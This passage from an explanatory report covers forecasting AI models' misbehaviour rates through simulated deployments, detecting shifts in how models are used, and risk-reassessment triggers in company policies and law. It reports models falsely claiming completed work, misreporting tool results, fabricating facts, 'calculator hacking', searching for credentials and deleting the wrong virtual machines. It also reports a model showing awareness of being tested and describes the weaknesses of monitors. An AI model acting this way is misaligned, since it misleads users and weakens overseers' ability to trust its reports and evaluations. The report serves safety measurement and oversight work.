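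A developer can combine the two methods by taking the old model's real rate and multiplying it by the simulated change:

$$f=r_{\text{old}}\times\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

where s is each model's rate in simulation. If the simulator underestimates a behaviour by the same factor for both models, the error cancels. For GPT-5.4's nine categories of disallowed content, this gives an average error (a geometric mean) of about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for assuming no change. Nine categories are too few to establish that the combination is better, but it makes sense to use the old model's real rate when it is available.

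The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before release. This is the only such example, so it is limited evidence of how much the audit would catch. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited real conversations and found nothing new. They calculated that a new behaviour would very probably appear at least ten times in the sample if its rate was above about 0.003% (an average of 20 cases in 700,000). Ruling out new behaviours above that rate assumes that the audit never misses anything that appears ten times. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

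### How much error came from changes in use?

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed or because the simulator differs from the real product. Write r for GPT-5.4's real rate, s₅.₄ for its simulated rate when it continues its own conversations, and s₅.₂ for its simulated rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast. Then

$$\frac{r}{s_{5.2}}=\frac{r}{s_{5.4}}\times\frac{s_{5.4}}{s_{5.2}}$$

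The first factor on the right is the simulator's error, since the model and conversations are the same in both rates. The second is the effect of the changed conversations. The two can partly cancel, for example if the simulator makes a rate look too low while the older conversations make it look too high.

Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off 21-fold, so the simulator must have contributed at least about eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

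The evidence from chat is encouraging for carrying rates over from one period to the next. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on 12 March. Over those six weeks, changes in the conversations shifted no behaviour's rate by more than about 2.5-fold. Even that figure includes some of the new model's own influence, because GPT-5.4 wrote the earlier replies in the newer conversations, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in the older ones.

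Larger changes in use could cause larger errors. In the invented example, moving from the old mix to the new one multiplies the overall rate by 3.4. The study could hardly have detected such a shift, because it excluded Codex and business accounts, where much agentic use takes place. It also cautions against reading its results as evidence of "robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", or sudden changes in what a model can do, such as gaining new tools.

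When use changes gradually, the researchers suggest forecasting from the most recent conversations. They had sampled from a long stretch of earlier use, which can give broader coverage and reduce the effect of seasonal patterns, but later analysis suggested that newer data would have been better. Even the most recent data can't cover a product that launches with the model, so the forecast would apply only to the kinds of use that existed before.

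### Forecasts from old public chats

WildChat provides a test with a much bigger gap between old and new use. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates in those replies with the models' real rates in ChatGPT.

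Forecasts from WildChat data had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data. They were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. For ordinary conversation, using data two or three years old made the forecasts worse but not useless. Individual forecasts could still be far off. In a version of the test with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% were within about 11-fold of the real rate.

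Outside researchers need public data because they can't see OpenAI's logs. They usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which the graders use to detect deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings almost matched. That agreement doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often other companies' models misbehave in real use, because real rates were available only for OpenAI's models.

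Forecasts based on WildChat had raw errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most relevant to agents as for the rest. The six are false claims of completed work, false promises of background work, fabricated facts, misreported tool results, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. An obvious explanation is that the WildChat sample contains few examples of the long tasks with tools that agents perform. About two-thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

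The figure of 37 probably overstates the typical difference. The same analysis found an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misaligned behaviours, including these six, so the average for the six could be at most about 5.5-fold, even if the forecasts for the other two were perfect. The 37 is probably a plain average of ratios, which a few extreme misses can raise sharply. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts from recent data, for example, calculator hacking alone raises the plain average from about 1.6-fold to 2.6-fold.

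Some of the difference also appears without old data. In those same GPT-5.4 forecasts, the average error is 4.7-fold for the six behaviours and 1.7-fold for the other 14. Calculator hacking accounts for all of this gap, since the other five behaviours average 1.5-fold. Most of the calculator hacking error came from the simulator. The gap is larger for WildChat, which suggests that old conversations add a good deal of error. But the two comparisons cover different models and perhaps different kinds of average, so subtracting one gap from the other wouldn't give the effect of missing overlap.

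Some evidence suggests that conversations from earlier use can expose a new failure if the simulation gives the model its current tools. In simulations built from WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking about as often as in real use, even though the behaviour was new with that model.

A better test would run WildChat and recent conversations through the same simulator and compare the two simulated rates for each behaviour. The simulator's errors would mostly cancel, so any difference between the rates would come mainly from the conversations. OpenAI already has both sets of replies.

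Even that wouldn't measure how well old chats predict agentic use, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. Sheahan and Carroll's result shows that WildChat poorly predicts some behaviours in a product that people still use mainly for chat, and its errors could be larger for Codex.

### Simulating the tools that agents use

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools by writing a plausible response whenever the agent ran a command or requested a web page.

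They tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 redoing the last turn of runs that GPT-5.4 had originally carried out. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could give the same response to the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access
- a database of past commands and responses
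- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

This is a large improvement, but it shows only that one judge couldn't distinguish the runs. A simulated run can look realistic and still give the wrong misbehaviour rate. The researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools fail too rarely would make an agent look safer than it is. The original run helps to reproduce such failures, but less so when the new model takes a different route, which is more likely in a long task.

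Comparing misbehaviour rates directly is more informative. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own runs with simulated tools, its rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is a weak check for rare, serious behaviour. At GPT-5.4's rate of about 10 severity 3 actions per 100,000 turns, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 on average, and chance alone could produce anywhere from 6 to 19.

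The sample also included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. Runs in which an agent edits a program in a folder are easy to include, but a simulator could reconstruct much less of a run in which an agent negotiates with a supplier by email. As people use agents for more kinds of work, the simulation could cover a shrinking share of use.

### Forecasts since the study

In a forum version of their paper, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI did not publish its next scorecard, which would have compared its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the model's real rates in ChatGPT. In the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said the simulation had changed too much since the GPT-5.5 card for a fair comparison, and promised to make this a priority for future cards.

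The July card checked the simulator by having GPT-5.5 redo its own ChatGPT conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance. This check does not test the forecast, because it leaves out any change in the conversations.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so that some of the simulator's errors would cancel. It highlighted changes that would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, but didn't correct for the number of behaviours it checked. If it checked 20 behaviours and none had changed, it would still highlight about two. The forecast 40% rise in sexual content and roughly 40% fall in poor responses on mental health could both be real, but the evidence for each is weaker than the 10%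 threshold suggests.

The same card gives some evidence that such forecasts hold up for agents, since the forecast rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's severity 3 actions was similar to the rise OpenAI saw in real use. However, some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made this an easier test than forecasting only from use of earlier models. OpenAI also cautions that use within the company differs from use outside it.

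In OpenAI's September simulation of internal Codex work, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severity 3 or higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same 54,218 tasks. That is a 53% reduction, but because the counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

The simulated tools were less convincing than in the June study. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, though the newer judge may have been better at spotting differences. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so expressed awareness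 doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could. Zvi, who expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, notes that OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra.

These cards don't yet show whether forecasts for agents are improving. Between July and September, OpenAI went from tracking 6 kinds of misaligned behaviour in Codex to 11, and the September card reports the new simulation but doesn't compare July's forecast with GPT-5.6 Sol's real rates. OpenAI could fix this by keeping each simulator and grader unchanged until it has scored the forecasts made with them, even if it uses newer versions for the next model.

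## How can a developer tell that the mix has moved enough to matter?

A forecast based on June's conversations becomes less useful as people start using the model differently, so a developer needs to notice such changes quickly. The developer can detect a change in the mix early from usage logs, which record what people ask for, which tools the model uses and often how closely someone supervises it. The logs don't show whether the model misbehaved, so the developer also needs people or a grading model to audit conversations, and counting rare failures this way takes a long time.

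In the invented example, as use shifts toward agents, the overall misbehaviour rate rises from 0.155% to 0.3% by the time unattended agents have grown from 1% to about 6.5% of use. A developer would usually need fewer than 100 correctly classified tasks to detect the growth in unattended agents' share, but about 5,800 audited tasks to detect the rise in misbehaviour.

### Comparing two samples of use

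The usual tool for logs is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain. If each logged task has a context label, a chi-squared test is enough. The developer counts the tasks in each context in an old sample and a new one, works out the counts to expect if both had the same mix, and adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count. For two samples of n tasks, with observed shares q₀ and q₁, this comes to

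$$X^2=n\sum_c\frac{[q_1(c)-q_0(c)]^2}{q_1(c)+q_0(c)}$$

If the mix of three contexts hasn't changed, X² exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the invented mix shifts at a steady rate from the old shares to the new ones over twelve months. After one month, unattended agents make up 2.2% of use and supervised agents 11.2%. If the developer compared 1,000 tasks from the start with 1,000 from this point, and both samples matched the true shares, X² would be 7.3. This is above 5.99, so the developer could detect the shift almost four months before the overall rate reaches 0.3%.

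Logs also contain far more than context labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect changes in complex data, using images. Their most successful method reduces each image to the probabilities that an existing classifier assigns to each possible label. It then compares the old and new distributions of each label's probability with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. With K labels, the method reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 5% divided by K. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm across the K tests at or below 5%.

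The method detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. An alternative is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones and check whether it beats guessing on images it hasn't seen. This approach detected 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000. Shifts that affected a tenth of the images were harder to detect than those that affected half. The first unattended agents would also make up a small part of use, so a developer who already knows that they matter should count them directly.

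Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated some of these experiments and found that separate tests detected none of the adversarial shifts in one image set, even with 1,000 images. Those shifts barely changed the distribution of any single pixel. Agents could cause a similar problem. If 15% of use is unattended and 20% involves payments, both shares could stay the same while unattended payments grew from 1% to 10% of use. The developer would have to track that combination to detect it.

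It also helps to log each user's group and region. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 models and tested them in 192 settings where real prompts differed over time, between user groups or between regions. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%, and losses were especially common when prompts came from different user groups or regions. The study measured how well models follow instructions, so the 73% can't be converted into a misbehaviour rate.

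### Why statistical significance is the wrong threshold

X² grows in proportion to n, so with enough data any real difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the share of supervised agents rises from 9% to 9.1% and the share of chat falls by the same amount. With a million tasks in each sample, X² is about 6.1, just above the threshold, and with ten million it is 61. But the overall misbehaviour rate rises only from 0.155% to 0.1554%. A developer with millions of conversations a day would get an alarm nearly every day.

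Rabanser and colleagues came across a real example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The statistical test gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, below the threshold of 6 in 100,000, but their check for harm classified the shift as harmless.

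The apparent size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) distorted MNIST images in several ways. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy the most.

Regular cycles also cause significant differences. Personal use rises on weekends, and Anthropic found that weekend work in Claude Code shifts from debugging and data storage toward games, quantitative trading and the design of AI agents. Comparing a Saturday with earlier Saturdays would keep the developer from mistaking this cycle for a trend. The cycle could still affect risk, because an agent that trades may misbehave more often than one that debugs, or do more harm when it misbehaves. So the developer needs to know how much a change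 raises the misbehaviour rate, whether or not the change is unusual.

### Raising an alarm only when risk has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a method that ignores harmless shifts. For misbehaviour, it would work like this:

1. The developer chooses a tolerance, meaning the largest increase in the misbehaviour rate that it is willing to ignore.
2. It uses audited cases from before deployment to calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on the original rate.
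3. As auditors check new cases, it keeps updating a lower confidence bound on the new rate. After k cases, this bound is Lₖ.
4. It raises an alarm as soon as

$$L_k>U+\varepsilon$$

where ε is the tolerance. The developer can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as 0.3%.

The lower bound has to remain valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary 95% bound is valid for one check at a sample size chosen in advance. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once. If the bound in step 2 has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, and the bound in step 3 has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

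Bounds on the rate of a rare behaviour need to account for how little the outcomes vary. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound that does not, would add about 1.4 percentage points to the original rate after 10,000 trials, which is nine times the invented model's starting rate of 0.155%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the variance are much tighter.

When use changes gradually, the method tracks the average rate since monitoring began, which rises more slowly than the current rate. In the invented example, the current rate passes 0.3% in month five, but this average doesn't pass it until month ten, even with perfect data. To reduce the delay, a developer can start a new test every month and raise an alarm when any test detects an increase. If each test has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

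Each new test should compare the current rate with the original rate or a fixed limit. In the example, the overall rate rises by about 0.03 percentage points a month. A developer who compared each month only with the previous one, with a tolerance of 0.05 points, would never get an alarm, even though the rate more than triples within a year.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a lower alarm threshold catches a change sooner but causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A developer can tolerate far more false alarms if each one only prompts more tests than if each one takes the product offline.

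### How many conversations does an audit need?

Suppose the known rate of a behaviour is p₀ and the developer wants to detect a rise to p₁. For rare behaviours, a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise needs approximately

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0}+0.84\sqrt{p_1}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

audited conversations. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, n is about 80,000. An audit of that size would find 8 cases on average at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the developer also had to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size, it would need more than twice as many conversations from each period.

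One person would need about 2,700 hours to read 80,000 conversations at two minutes each. An automated grader is much faster. Williams and colleagues graded two weeks of GPT-5.4 conversations, about 50,000 from each day, so at that rate a sample of 80,000 would take less than two days to collect. But if unattended agents made up 1% of the sample, collecting 80,000 of their tasks would take about 160 days. The developer can shorten this by sampling a larger share of unattended tasks and weighting the results to match actual use.

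A developer can also combine a few human judgements with many automated ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to correct a grading model's mistakes. Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of the tasks that nobody has reviewed. Among the reviewed tasks, it flags 0.6%, while people find misbehaviour in 0.4%. The grader's rate is 0.2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the unreviewed tasks is 0.3%. A poor grader makes this estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

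The researchers tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Monitoring with the labelled questions alone raised an alarm at around step 530. Adding the unlabelled questions brought the alarm forward to around step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest grader they tried. The improvement is useful, but even the fastest version raised the alarm about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

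Some methods work without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks estimated errors and raises an alarm only when they increase significantly. Zhang and colleagues point out that guarantees for such methods depend on assumptions about the model that are hard to verify. In their image test, a different label-free method never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

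Auditors can also concentrate on the cases that look least like earlier use. Rabanser and colleagues used their old-versus-new classifier to pick out these cases, then checked the main model's accuracy on them. This gave a good approximation of its accuracy on the new data with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the full sample would have needed. The method would work less well for rare misbehaviour. If an agent fails on 2% of tasks, a review of 100 tasks would find only about two failures, and the failure rate among the most unusual tasks may not be typical. A high rate among them would still be a reason to run more tests on the new use.

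### Three measures to watch

A developer can get an earlier warning by combining current logs with existing test results. Three measures would cover most of what they need to know: the reweighted rate under the current mix, the effective sample size of the existing tests, and the uncovered share. This combination is an illustration, not an established standard. The table applies it to the invented example, starting with the 10,000 trials described earlier and assuming their measured rates are exact. At the end of month seven, the developer also introduces untested agents with live credentials. These agents' share of use grows by one percentage point a month, and the other contexts split the rest in the same proportions as before.

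| End of month | Reweighted rate, tested contexts | Effective sample size | Uncovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155% | 10,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 8,470 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 6,660 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.34% | 5,810 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.43% | 3,810 | 2% |
| 12 | 0.525% | 2,570 | 5% |

If the limit is 0.3%, the reweighted rate crosses it in month five. A developer who reviews the rate every six months would find it at 0.34% in month six. The delay is that short only because of when the reviews fall. If they took place in months four and ten, the developer would find 0.28% and then 0.46%.

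The developer should update the shares at least weekly. If it averaged them over whole months, the figure for month five would be 0.294%, just below the limit. The developer wouldn't see that the limit had been crossed until the end of month six, when the six-monthly review would have shown it anyway.

The date of the alarm also depends heavily on the original tests. The 2% rate for unattended agents comes from two failures in 100 trials. With one failure, the alarm would have come in month nine, and with three, in month four. Collecting more logs wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the tested rate. A cautious developer could raise the alarm when the upper end of the reweighted rate's confidence interval crosses 0.3%, rather than waiting for the rate itself to cross. With a one-sided 95% interval, that would happen in about month two. The sensible response would then be to run more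 unattended trials.

The effective sample size falls below half its original value in month eight. The developer should still consider it together with the number of trials in each context.

The agents with live credentials show up only in the uncovered share. In the worst case, where those agents always misbehave, an uncovered share of 0.15% would be enough to break the 0.3% limit under the original mix, and 0.05% would be enough by month three. Few developers could keep the uncovered share that low, but developers can test a new context before it launches, when they know its share is about to rise from zero.

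None of the three measures can detect a change in how often the model misbehaves within a context. If an update at the start of the year had doubled the unattended agent's failure rate to 4%, the true overall rate would have passed 0.3% in month three. The reweighted rate, still based on 2%, would not have passed it until month five. The developer therefore still needs regular audits, especially of unattended agents, where an error in the tested rate has the largest effect.

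### What providers cannot see

These measurements are easiest when the developer runs the whole product. Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it can estimate each context's share of API tool calls but not its share of runs. It needs the share of runs to use a misbehaviour rate measured per run. It would help if customers attached a shared identifier to every request in a run, and Anthropic has called for research across the industry on linking requests without compromising privacy.

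It is also hard for Anthropic to see customers' own safeguards, such as later checks by staff or software that blocks certain actions, so a well-supervised agent could look unsupervised. Anthropic also can't reliably tell real actions from safety tests, so a company that tests its agents with fake data thefts could appear to have started a dangerous new use.

Auditors can't use some conversations, even in the provider's own products. Williams and colleagues, for example, used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A provider also can't audit conversations it has deleted. If people who refuse to share their data also use agents differently, for instance with more confidential files, a larger sample of everyone else's conversations won't correct the estimate. With open-weight models, the developer may have no logs at all.

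Privacy-preserving classification can fill part of the gap. An automated system labels each conversation, and analysts see only totals for large groups. Anthropic says its own version can show whether use is moving toward riskier and more autonomous tasks. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a similar approach in a service with hundreds of millions of users, which converts requests into structured attributes and looks for changes in those instead of in the text. The attributes carried some information about whether users were satisfied, but users can be satisfied with an agent that behaves badly, for example by falsely reporting a job as finished.

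Protecting privacy can also hide new uses. Anthropic's system leaves out groups with too few customers or tool calls, so a new kind of agent that only a handful of companies use won't appear in the results. A developer could still calculate and publish the combined share of the omitted groups without knowing what those companies are doing, and investigate if that share grows.

A change of classifier can cause a false alarm. If the provider switches to one that is better at recognising unattended work, the measured share of unattended agents will jump even if actual use has not changed. Running the old and new classifiers on the same set of conversations would show how much of the jump comes from the switch.

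## Which triggers for a new risk assessment have been proposed or adopted?

Noticing that use has changed helps only if someone must then reassess the risk. A trigger is an event or measured threshold that creates this duty. Companies and lawmakers have mostly tied triggers to a date, a new model, a dangerous capability or an incident, and rarely to how people use a model already on the market.

In the invented example, one version of the model stays in service all year while unattended agents grow from 1% to 15% of use, and the overall misbehaviour rate more than triples. Only a trigger tied to use would respond to the growth in unattended agents. A trigger for new models or new capabilities would never fire, because the model is the same. An incident trigger would fire only after something had gone badly wrong, and a calendar trigger would fire on its set date regardless of how people were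 using the model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every company policy METR studied in August 2024 relied on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The policies also focus on disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from an agent cleaning up the wrong three virtual machines, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, falls far below that scale. So these policies don't require anyone to recalculate the rate of everyday misbehaviour, although wider access and less supervision could also raise the risk of a disaster.

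### Anthropic's move to a calendar

Anthropic's early triggers were tied to a model's development rather than its use. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on the policy's web page that one round of evaluations finished three days late, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

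Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

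One part of Anthropic's new policy does depend on use. Its "capability or usage" threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could therefore push an unchanged model over this threshold by giving it more access. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. But the policy gives no measure of reliance or access, so outsiders can't tell how much more of either would meet the threshold.

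Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed. The second condition might cover an internal model that staff start using with much more autonomy, if Anthropic hasn't analysed that model before. Neither condition covers a public model whose users start letting it act without their approval.

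A change in public use could therefore go unreported for up to about seven months. If it began just after one report's coverage date, that report could come out a month later without covering it, and the next could follow six months after that. In the invented example, the overall rate would have risen from 0.155% to about 0.37% by then.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026, according to an outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). On the same day, the company replaced manual approval with auto mode as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so the report couldn't include evidence of how people worked under the new default. Because the change involved no new model, it didn't require an extra analysis, and the next report could come as late as 14 February 2027.

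Anthropic could choose to act sooner. But its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, says the company expects to redo the analysis for new training runs that could change its conclusions, and mentions no similar plan for new uses. The update does count deployment and usage patterns among its evidence. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes the company's safety roadmap as fully subject to change, which makes the regular reports one of the policy's firmer commitments.

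### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, comes closer to a use trigger. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. This includes a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as a major new feature, if an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

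This clause could cover dots, the OpenAI agents that start work without a prompt, because OpenAI changed what an agent could do on its own and knew the launch date in advance. It fits gradual changes by users much less well. When OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff switched to Codex, they adopted an existing product, and nobody had updated a deployment.

Such a change might fall under a second clause, in which OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Its examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include restricted permissions and effective oversight by people or other AI systems. If OpenAI had judged an agent safe because users would approve its riskiest actions, and the logs then showed that most users had turned approval off, that would be good evidence that the safeguard no longer worked. But the framework sets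 no deadline for the review, and someone would have to check the logs to find this evidence.

OpenAI is revising the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed evidence that an upcoming model was close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. These reviews consider both the model's capability and access to it. But a change in how people use a model after its public release doesn't trigger another of these reviews.

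OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. For models covered by the EU AI Act, the company will update its Model Report, the document that sets out a model's risks and safeguards, if something materially undermines its case for accepting those risks. Its examples include a serious incident, a material change in capabilities, and a case where the model's use or its integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. The last example is an explicit use trigger. OpenAI says it will complete a systemic risk assessment before it updates the report.

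This wording is a problem in practice because OpenAI has no duty to measure the risk until it has reason to think the risk has risen. A threshold on the deployment mix would avoid this, since OpenAI can count unattended runs without knowing how many went wrong. Under the framework, OpenAI already documents why it accepts a model's risks and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It could add a threshold there, for instance by stating that the reasoning assumes unattended agents handle less than 5% of tasks.

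OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. In the invented example, capabilities never change, so OpenAI could skip every six-monthly update and would rely entirely on noticing that use had raised the risk. OpenAI "may" also run lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed, but the framework doesn't require them.

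Google DeepMind began with triggers much like Anthropic's. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The trigger for internal deployments wouldn't cover a public model that people gradually leave unattended.

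### What the law requires

The OpenAI policy on Model Reports follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, gives examples of reasons to update a Model Report, including new access to tools and material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

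The code is somewhat stricter than OpenAI's summary of it. A developer can skip the six-monthly update for an unchanged model only if the model's affordances (what its tools and access let it do) have also stayed the same. An agent that gained live credentials would therefore need the update, even if its capabilities were identical. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable" amount of time after learning of the problem, which could be weeks or months. METR (2025) drafted an example company framework based on the code, with one section on monitoring after release and another on updating reports. A developer could connect the two by stating which monitoring results require an update.

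The AI Act itself has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The provider needs a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

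An agent might suggest which applicants to reject, with a recruiter approving each decision. If the provider ships an unplanned update that lets the agent reject people by itself, that is probably a substantial modification. If recruiters instead start approving every suggestion without reading it, the system hasn't changed and the rule probably doesn't apply, even though the effect on applicants could be nearly identical. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which ought to reveal this change in use. But these duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

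California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer defines what counts as substantial in its own framework, which it must review once a year. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A developer that gave its internal agents more autonomy might therefore report on it fairly soon, but the law has no similar requirement for changes in how customers use the models.

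New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Both laws focus on models, which is unsurprising because companies had built their safety frameworks around capabilities, and GovAI notes that those frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and the EU's rules.

| Scheme | Calendar | New model or capability | Incident or failed safeguard | Change of use with the same model |
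|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models | No separate trigger | Waits for the next report, except perhaps for some internal models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None | Assessment before deployment | Review if safeguards seem to be failing | Only if OpenAI changes the deployment conditions or finds that a safeguard has failed |
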